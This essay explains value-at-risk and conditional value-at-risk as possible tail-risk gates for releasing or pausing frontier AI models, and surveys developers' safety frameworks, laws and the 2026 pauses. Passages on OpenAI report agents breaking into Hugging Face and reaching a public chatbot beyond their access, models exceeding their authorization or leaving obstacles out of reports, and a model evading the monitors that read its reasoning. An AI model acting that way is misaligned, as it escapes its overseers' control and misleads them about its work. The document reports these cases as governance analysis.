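# Tail-Risk Thresholds for Releasing or Pausing Frontier AI Models

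## What do value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk measure?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure that began in finance, is the average loss over a decision's worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, sometimes face decisions where the worst outcomes matter more than the typical one. They could set a ceiling on CVaR for such decisions.

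A developer that has finished a model can release it, restrict it (for instance, by offering it only to vetted customers or blocking some of its uses), or pause. A pause is a halt to training, internal use or release until a stated condition holds. A company that delays a release may still use the model internally. A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets out what the developer must show before it releases a model. Such a gate naturally belongs in a safety framework, the developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

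A gate can use a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, at which the developer must add further safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A model with good safeguards may exceed a capability threshold but stay under a risk threshold. A limit on CVaR is a risk threshold, so it requires an estimate of harm, not only a test of what the model can do.

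### The loss

The estimate concerns the loss L, which is the harm attributed to a release over a stated period, measured in one unit such as deaths or dollars. L does not include benefits. Because nobody knows L before the release, it is a random variable, which in the simplest case is a list of possible losses with a probability for each. A one-year loss excludes harm that occurs in the thirteenth month, and a loss in dollars that includes deaths requires a dollar value for a life.

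The developer also has to decide what counts as one outcome. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to toxic output from large language models, where it measures the expected severity of the most harmful texts that a model generates. Each text is one outcome, and a model in use produces a great many. For a release decision, one outcome is everything that follows from the release in, say, a year, and that year happens only once. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but there is much less evidence for estimating the CVaR of a release.

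An invented example makes the definitions concrete. Suppose that a release causes, within a year:

- no loss with probability 98.9%
- a $1bn loss with probability 1%
- a $100bn loss with probability 0.1%

The expected loss, the probability-weighted average over all outcomes, is 0.01 × $1bn + 0.001 × $100bn = $0.11bn. No single outcome matches this figure. The release usually causes no loss, but it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100bn loss, about 900 times the average.

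### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. The number α is the tail level. At α = 99%, the worst 1% of outcomes is the tail. In symbols:

VaR = min { z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ α }

In the example, the probability that the loss is zero is 98.9%, just short of 99%. The probability that the loss is at most $1bn is 99.9%, which exceeds 99%. So the VaR at the 99% tail level is $1bn.

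VaR marks where the tail starts but does not measure how severe the losses beyond that point are. If the rarest outcome cost $1,000bn instead of $100bn, VaR would still be $1bn. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives a financial example in which certain option positions carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss that VaR may not register. A developer using VaR to assess catastrophic risk would face much the same problem.

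### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 1−α share of outcomes, which is the worst 1% when α = 99%. The calculation for the example starts with the most severe outcome and adds less severe ones until their probabilities total 1%. The $100bn loss accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that total, and the $1bn loss accounts for the other 0.9. The $1bn loss has a probability of 1%, so the remaining 0.1 points of its probability fall outside the tail.

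| Loss | Probability | Part inside the worst 1% | Contribution to CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 98.9% | none | $0 |
| $1bn | 1% | 0.9 points | $0.9bn |
| $100bn | 0.1% | 0.1 points | $10bn |

CVaR is therefore $10.9bn, about 100 times the expected loss and 11 times VaR. If the rarest loss were $1,000bn, CVaR would rise to $100.9bn.

The common description of CVaR as "the average loss beyond VaR" is correct when losses vary continuously, so that no single value has a probability of its own, but not for a list of separate outcomes like this one. The only loss beyond the VaR of $1bn is the $100bn loss, so the average loss beyond VaR is $100bn. Averaging the losses "at or beyond VaR" adds the whole 1% probability of a $1bn loss, which gives a group with a total probability of 1.1% and an average loss of $10bn. Neither figure is the CVaR, because neither group makes up exactly 1% of outcomes.

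The error can change a decision. Suppose the developer's loss limit B, the highest CVaR its gate accepts, is $20bn. The true CVaR of $10.9bn is under the limit, but someone who took "beyond VaR" literally would get $100bn and block the release.

*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) defines CVaR for such cases. The definition keeps only the part of the distribution above the level α and rescales it so that its probabilities add up to one. If a single outcome straddles the boundary, the definition splits it, as the table splits the $1bn loss. The paper also shows that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the losses strictly above VaR. In the example the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 × $1bn + 0.1 × $100bn again gives $10.9bn.

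Sarykalin and colleagues use six equally likely scenarios to show how CVaR can split a scenario. At a tail level of two thirds, the tail is the worst third, or two whole scenarios, and CVaR is the plain average of their losses. At a tail level of 7/12, the tail contains two and a half scenarios, so CVaR gives the two worst losses a weight of 2/5 each and the third worst a weight of 1/5.

Splitting the outcome that straddles the boundary matters in practice because a risk assessment for an AI release will often be a short list of scenarios with rough probabilities, and such a list almost always has one. Splitting it also keeps CVaR stable. In the example, VaR is zero at a tail level of 98.9% and jumps to $1bn as soon as the level is any higher, whereas Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR changes continuously with the tail level.

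### The minimum formula

There is a second way to write CVaR, and it avoids the trouble with boundaries altogether:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here η is any trial amount, E is the expected value, and (L − η)⁺ is the part of the loss above η, or zero if the loss does not reach η.

The formula can be read as a search for the reserve with the lowest total cost. The developer sets aside η, and each dollar of expected loss beyond that reserve counts 1/(1 − α) times, or 100 times at α = 99%. Adding a dollar to the reserve therefore saves $100 times the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve. That probability is 1.1% for reserves below $1bn, so each added dollar saves $1.10. At $1bn the probability drops to 0.1%, and each further dollar saves only ten cents. The total cost is therefore lowest at a reserve of $1bn, which is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that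 this holds in general, so one calculation yields both measures: VaR is the η that minimizes the total cost (the lowest one, if there are several), and CVaR is that minimum cost.

We can check the earlier figure by setting η = $1bn in the formula. The loss exceeds $1bn only in the $100bn outcome, which has a probability of 0.1%, so the expected excess is 0.1% of $99bn, or $0.099bn. Dividing by 0.01 gives $9.9bn, and adding the $1bn reserve gives $10.9bn.

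Other values of η give larger results, such as $11bn at η = 0 and $11.8bn at η = $2bn. CVaR is the minimum over all values of η, so a developer that has the right probabilities but is unsure of VaR can use a guess for η without understating CVaR. Setting η = 0 shows that, if losses are never negative, CVaR is at most the expected loss divided by 1 − α, which in the example is $0.11bn / 0.01 = $11bn.

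To apply the formula to recorded losses, Chen and colleagues replace the expected value with a plain average over the losses observed so far and take the minimum as before.

### Where the measures come from

VaR became the standard measure of financial risk in the 1990s, and regulators wrote it into the rules for banks. Critics followed. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk ought to have and called any measure with all four "coherent". Put in terms of losses, the requirements are these:

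- A loss that is certain has a risk equal to its own size.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- If one position never loses less than another, its risk is not lower.
- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last requirement, which mathematicians call subadditivity. Suppose two copies of the invented release are independent and the tail level is 98.5%. Each release alone has a 98.9% chance of no loss, so each has a VaR of zero. The chance of no loss from either is only 97.8%, so the VaR of the pair is $1bn, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. CVaR meets the requirement in this example, at about $14.2bn for the pair and $14.7bn for the two counted separately.

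In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a talk on the same work, Heath pointed out that using VaR can discourage diversification and that a firm cannot use VaR to divide a risk limit among its activities. The second point also applies to a developer with several models. If each model stays within its own CVaR limit, their combined CVaR cannot exceed the sum of the limits, whether or not their failures are linked, but combined VaR can exceed the sum of the VaR limits even when each model stays within its own.

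*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) introduced the name CVaR. The paper was about choosing portfolios, and the minimum formula turned that problem into one that standard software could often solve. It dealt with continuous losses, and the 2002 paper added the splitting of outcomes. The computational advantage matters little for a release gate, since a developer compares a handful of options rather than thousands of possible portfolios. CVaR is still useful there because it accounts for the size of the worst losses and has a definite value for any list of outcomes.

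### Two kinds of confidence

The discussion so far has treated the probabilities as known, which is true in the example only because they were invented. No developer knows the real probabilities. The terminology can be misleading here because writers on finance usually call α the "confidence level", while statisticians use nearly the same phrase for something else.

The tail level α is a choice about which outcomes to include. A developer that sets α at 99% for conditional value-at-risk averages losses over the worst 1% of outcomes. The 99% is not a degree of certainty, and the developer would have to choose a tail level even if it knew every probability exactly.

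Statistical confidence, written 1−δ, is how often a method of computing bounds from data gives bounds that hold. It describes the evidence, and would be unnecessary if developers knew the true value. If developers use a method with 95% statistical confidence in a large number of assessments, its upper bound will be at or above the true value in at least 95% of them, provided the method's assumptions are true.

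In the statement "we are 95% confident that the 99% CVaR is below B", the 99% defines the quantity being bounded, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. The 95% describes the reliability of the method used to show that this average is below B. It does not mean that the release has a 95% chance of doing no harm, or that 5% of outcomes are catastrophic. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) gives results of this form, in which, with probability at least 1−δ, CVaR is below a bound computed from a sample. Its upper bounds require a known maximum loss, which is hard to establish when the loss is a catastrophe.

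A gate needs to specify both a tail level and a statistical confidence. Without a statistical confidence, the developer could pass by reporting its best guess of $10.9bn, even with little evidence for it. Without a tail level, it is unclear which loss "95% confident that the loss is below $20bn" refers to, and the developer could meet the requirement with an expected loss of $0.11bn.

The example also shows how easily a best guess can mislead. Of the $10.9bn, $10bn comes from the single outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. If the true probability is two in a thousand, and the chance of no loss is lower by the same amount, VaR stays at $1bn but CVaR rises to $20.8bn, which puts the release over the limit. An error of a tenth of a percentage point, in the probability that the developer is least able to check, has reversed the decision. Sarykalin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.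 They write that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable, and that CVaR gives an adequate picture of extreme risks only if the estimates of the extreme losses are right. For some uses, they even consider it an advantage that VaR leaves out the part of the distribution where the models are poor. I doubt that this is much of a defence for a gate meant to guard against catastrophe, because the catastrophic losses are in the part that VaR leaves out.

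Recent work on machine learning also separates risk under a known distribution from uncertainty about the distribution itself. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, observe that CVaR guards against bad outcomes once the distribution is fixed, and that uncertainty about the distribution needs separate treatment. They represent this uncertainty with a set of plausible distributions and guard against the worst of them. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, first derives the use of VaR for a decision-maker who knows the probabilities, then turns to one who has to learn them from data.

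Notation in this literature is inconsistent. Pariente and Indelman use α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so their 0.01 corresponds to a tail level of 99%, yet they call α a confidence level. Chen and colleagues use β for the tail level and α for the limit on CVaR itself. A developer that writes "CVaR at 5%" into a safety framework should therefore state whether it means the worst 5% of outcomes or a 5% chance that its bound is wrong.

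## What decides whether a developer releases or pauses a model today?

None of the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sets a limit on CVaR, VaR or any other measure of the worst outcomes. Most of their criteria for releasing or pausing a model are capability thresholds. The developer tests what a model can do and adds safeguards if it can do something dangerous, and senior staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer does not have to show that an estimated loss is below a stated figure.

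Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI still assigns risk levels under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), although Axios reported in August that a new version was on the way (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains who decides what under the current version. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also in its second version. The three developers' frameworks compare as follows.

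| Developer | What it assesses | Condition for release | What can halt development | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a model crosses any of four capability or usage thresholds | Approval based on the company's own risk assessment | A weak safety argument, but only in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Whether a model reaches High or Critical capability in a tracked category, such as cybersecurity | From High upwards, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | At Critical, a lack of such safeguards during development | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
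| Meta | Whether a model could contribute to listed routes to catastrophe | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | A Critical rating, until safeguards bring the risk down | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

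### How the thresholds work

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another concerns automated research. It is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. For example, if the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to apply.

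Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends partly on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. But in its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic used to require a fixed list of controls when a model crossed a threshold. It came to find such lists too rigid, and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that stolen or misused models will not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it if other developers do not. It does promise a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards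 and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

Some of these reports may argue from marginal risk, claiming that a model adds little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Marginal risk would also matter for a limit on CVaR. If criminals could carry out the same $100bn attack with a rival's model, a developer might attribute almost none of the loss to its own release. A gate would need rules, set in advance, for attributing such losses. Otherwise, the developer could pass simply because its competitors were careless.

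At OpenAI, the hard question is what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, approves of the direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. A Critical rating does not rule out release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without human direction. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

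Meta's staff and outside experts list catastrophic outcomes, describe "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, and test whether a model could substantially contribute to any of those scenarios. They test the model before adding safeguards and give it the tools it would have in use. Meta calls the result an upper bound on the model's risk. The bound reflects these generous test conditions and is not a statistical one, since Meta does not state how often the method would be right.

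Two of Meta's rules treat uncertainty about rare catastrophes in opposite ways. The first counts uncertainty against the model, as a rule meant for tail risks should: a model can receive a Critical rating if its release would make possible a new kind of catastrophe whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately bound. Under the second, Meta includes an outcome in the framework only if it can identify a causal route to it and simulate a scenario along that route. Meta puts catastrophes that nobody yet knows how to simulate on a list for further research, and no threshold applies to them in the meantime.

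### The numbers that do exist

xAI has come closest to a numerical release gate. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set two criteria for release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief.

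Both rates measure how often a model misbehaves, and neither limits the loss that results. Suppose two models each answer 4% of restricted queries, so both pass. If one answers only questions that any textbook covers, while the other gives away the hardest step in making a pathogen, the second could do far more harm. The harm also depends on the number of queries, since at 4%, a thousand restricted queries produce 40 answers and a million produce 40,000. To turn the rate into a loss, xAI would have to estimate how many such queries people will send, how often an answer enables an attack that would otherwise have failed, and how much damage the attack does. The dishonesty rate is an even poorer measure of loss, because it gives a harmless fib the same weight as a lie that hides sabotage.

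Other numbers in use or under discussion measure ability. One of Meta's scenarios involves software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide capability limits at the end of November 2026. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could not argue its way around a perplexity limit, but the limit would not measure how much harm a model might do.

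### How the frameworks compare with other industries

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has measured how far the frameworks are from stating a limit on risk. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. To meet them, a company would state the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. It would then choose measurable indicators of danger and safeguard strength, and commit to pausing development or deployment whenever the safeguards fell short.

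Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The team also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The total was 54%, which suggests that most companies could improve considerably just by imitating each other. The score for risk analysis and evaluation was only 39%, the lowest of the four areas, so a developer that wants a quantitative limit on risk has few examples to copy. Researchers have proposed deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, but the companies' own thresholds are mostly not derived this way.

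The commitments to halt work were vague as well. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry.

These scores record whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and the scoring involves subjective judgment. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, but the newer documents have much the same gap. Meta's current framework allows development of a Critical model to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and doesn't define "acceptable" numerically.

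### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring a risk threshold. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The July 2025 Code requires signatories to set risk acceptance criteria in advance, with a safety margin, and to proceed with development or release only if they find the risks acceptable under those criteria.

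The Code requires the criteria to be measurable, but it lets companies define them by model capabilities and add risk estimates if they choose. It would therefore allow a limit on CVaR, but also a capability threshold with no probability or loss attached, the kind most companies already have.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a framework is hard to violate if it mostly lists steps the developer "may consider".

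The law has a definition of catastrophic risk that a developer could use. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

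New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn in damage. It also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. This would have set a legal condition for release, though the bill didn't put a number on "unreasonable". Later amendments brought the act close to California's disclosure model.

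A small difference between these definitions can greatly change a release's probability of catastrophe. Suppose that each possible loss from the invented release comes from a single incident of a kind that the laws cover. California counts losses of *more than* $1bn, so only the $100bn outcome qualifies, and the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%. The New York bill of 2025 counted losses of *at least* $1bn, which adds the $1bn outcome and raises the probability to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

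Either definition could help a developer decide which outcomes its risk estimate has to include. But both set a threshold and do not reflect how far a loss exceeds it, a weakness they share with VaR. The thresholds also vary widely. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that standard, even the $100bn outcome might not count as severe.

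### How the halts of 2026 came about

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In Version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep this commitment regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

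Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that have crossed its threshold for automated research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It then delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

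The commitment to delay therefore does not cover a close race against careless rivals, which is probably when a pause would set the developer back most and the pressure to skip it would be greatest.

How much changed is open to dispute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem partly right, but the old wording had the advantage that outsiders could see when the company departed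 from it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In response, OpenAI immediately halted internal research runs that used its frontier models and could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then allowed these runs to resume one by one as it secured them.

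A second reason for caution came within weeks, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence was internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. This cautious standard resembles the use of an upper bound, because the company acted on the worst case its evidence left open rather than on its best guess. But OpenAI applied the standard only to what the model could do, and published no estimate of the harm that might follow.

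OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reported that the company had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other Astra workloads were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

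More incidents led to a wider halt in September, covering both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. In one incident, according to InfoCom, an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that training had resumed by November, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. That change fixed the specific problem behind the halt and allowed work to restart.

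OpenAI has since tried to turn these reactions into a procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though the company grants that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before external release.

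The clearest refusal to release a model also came on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its Astra model, because the update "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company told Bloomberg and others that the new model was not good enough at staying within the scope of its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are alignment failures, meaning that the model did not behave as its developer intended. A capability threshold alone would not have stopped this release, since OpenAI had already released the previous Astra model at the Critical level.

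OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far, and the model may well have improved on GPT-6.1. But poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding GPT-6.1 back, and without a stated pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

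At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted six more weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect its models against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive and not a response to any safety or security risk.

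The policy permits this choice, since Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause even when the policy does not require it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. When Anthropic delayed pretraining, it set a month for the work to begin rather than a risk threshold specifying what evidence had to exist first.

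## When does conditional value-at-risk say more than expected loss or the probability of catastrophe?

A developer that wants a numerical limit on harm could cap something simpler than CVaR, namely the expected loss, the probability of losing more than a stated amount, or VaR. The last two are the same rule by definition, since a release has a 99% VaR of at most $20bn exactly when its chance of losing more than $20bn is at most 1%. Lowering that probability cap to 0.05% is the same as applying the $20bn limit to VaR at the 99.95% level.

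### Different releases, same result

The table compares the invented release with four variations on it. VaR and CVaR are at the 99% tail level.

| Release | Expected loss | Chance of losing more than $20bn | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented release | $0.11bn | 0.1% | $1bn | $10.9bn |
| Larger catastrophe: $1,000bn instead of $100bn | $1.01bn | 0.1% | $1bn | $100.9bn |
| Frequent loss: $1.1bn with probability 10%, otherwise nothing | $0.11bn | 0 | $1.1bn | $1.1bn |
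| Routine harm: $0.5bn in the years that had no loss | $0.60bn | 0.1% | $1bn | $10.9bn |
| Single mid-sized loss: $10.9bn with probability 1%, otherwise nothing | $0.11bn | 0 | $0 | $10.9bn |

A cap on expected loss does not distinguish the hypothetical release from the frequent loss, although the release has ten times the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). A cap on the probability of catastrophe does not account for the tenfold increase in the catastrophe's size.

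CVaR has gaps too. It excludes the routine harm, which raises the expected loss more than fivefold, because that harm falls outside the worst 1% of outcomes. It also doesn't distinguish the invented release from the single mid-sized loss, because it averages the losses in the tail, so a small chance of $100bn can count the same as a larger chance of $10.9bn. A developer that cares about this difference could raise the tail level to 99.9%, where CVaR is $100bn for the invented release and still $10.9bn for the mid-sized loss.

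The weakness of expected loss matters because a current proposal relies on this measure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare developers' misuse thresholds by expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, then add up the results. For cyberattacks, they compare the total with $1bn, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. On their illustrative numbers, a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would stay below $1bn a year only if access restrictions cut its exposure to about 1.5% of a publicly available model's.

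Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their total covers a whole year, while California's $1bn refers to a single incident. The same expected annual loss can come from many small incidents or from one rare, large one. Suppose criminals make 10,000 independent attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of causing $1m in damage. The expected loss is $1bn, and because the total varies little from year to year, CVaR is only about $1.08bn. A single attempt with a 1% chance of causing $100bn in damage has the same expected loss but a CVaR of $100bn.

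*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a risk threshold can be one pair of likelihood and severity or a series of pairs, and that a series seems much more common where regulators in other industries limit deaths. The pairs form a line when plotted as frequency against number of deaths on an F/N diagram. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many fields, includes American guidelines for dams that use a chart of this kind. If such a line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely.

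A limit B on CVaR implies a line with the same slope. If losses of at least x, where x is above B, have probability q, they contribute at least qx/(1−α) to CVaR. The release can therefore pass only if q is at most (1−α)B/x. With a tail level α of 99% and a limit B of $20bn, the probability can be at most 0.2% for losses of $100bn or more and 0.02% for losses of $1,000bn or more.

The line on its own is a weaker rule because it applies to each size of loss separately, while CVaR combines them. A release with a 0.8% chance of a $20bn loss, a 0.18% chance of a $100bn loss and a 0.02% chance of a $1,000bn loss never goes above the line, but its CVaR is $54bn.

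### A single all-or-nothing catastrophe

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns one outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose the only possible loss is M, with probability p. If p is at most 1−α, the tail contains the whole catastrophe, and outcomes with no loss fill the rest of it:

CVaR = [p × M + (1 − α − p) × 0] / (1 − α) = pM / (1 − α)

If p is greater than 1−α, the catastrophe fills the whole tail and CVaR is simply M.

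The minimum formula gives the same answer. For a reserve η between zero and M, the quantity to minimise is η + p(M − η)/(1 − α), which is linear in η with slope 1 − p/(1 − α). When p is below 1 − α, the slope is positive, so the minimum is pM/(1 − α), at η = 0. When p is above 1 − α, the slope is negative, so the minimum is M, at η = M.

For a single catastrophe with a probability of at most 1−α, CVaR is the expected loss divided by 1−α. If the loss M is $100bn, a CVaR limit of $20bn at the 99% tail level limits the probability p to 0.2%. Capping expected loss at $0.2bn or the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% has the same effect, so using CVaR here would complicate the calculation without changing the decision. A $20bn limit on VaR would be looser than all three, since VaR stays at zero until p passes 1%.

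CVaR stops rising once p passes 1%, so it is $100bn whether p is 2% or 50%. The gate rightly rejects both, but a developer that cut the probability from 50% to 2% would see no improvement in CVaR, even though the expected loss would fall 25-fold. If the limit were $100bn or more, even a release that was certain to cause the catastrophe would pass.

CVaR can therefore add information only when losses of several sizes are possible, and even then it does not always do so. If the total probability of loss is at most 1−α, every loss is in the tail, and CVaR is again the expected loss divided by 1−α. The invented release nearly meets this condition. Its total probability of loss is 1.1%, so its CVaR of $10.9bn is close to 100 times its expected loss.

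A real model with millions of users will probably contribute to some fraud or costly mistakes every year, much like the routine harm in the table. A $0.2bn cap on expected loss would block its release because of that everyday harm, even though the harm doesn't raise the chance of a $100bn loss. A developer may also want to limit everyday harm, but that decision is separate from whether the risk of catastrophe is acceptable. CVaR measures catastrophic risk separately from everyday harm and, unlike a probability cap, accounts for how large the catastrophe would be.

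### Extinction and permanent loss of control

All of this assumes that the developer can put a figure on M. For human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, many people would object that no finite figure is right. If M is infinite, then any probability above zero makes CVaR infinite, and the gate rejects a release with a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as firmly as one with a 10% chance. Expected loss has the same problem. (A distribution can also have an infinite average when every possible loss is finite, but that is a problem of estimation.)

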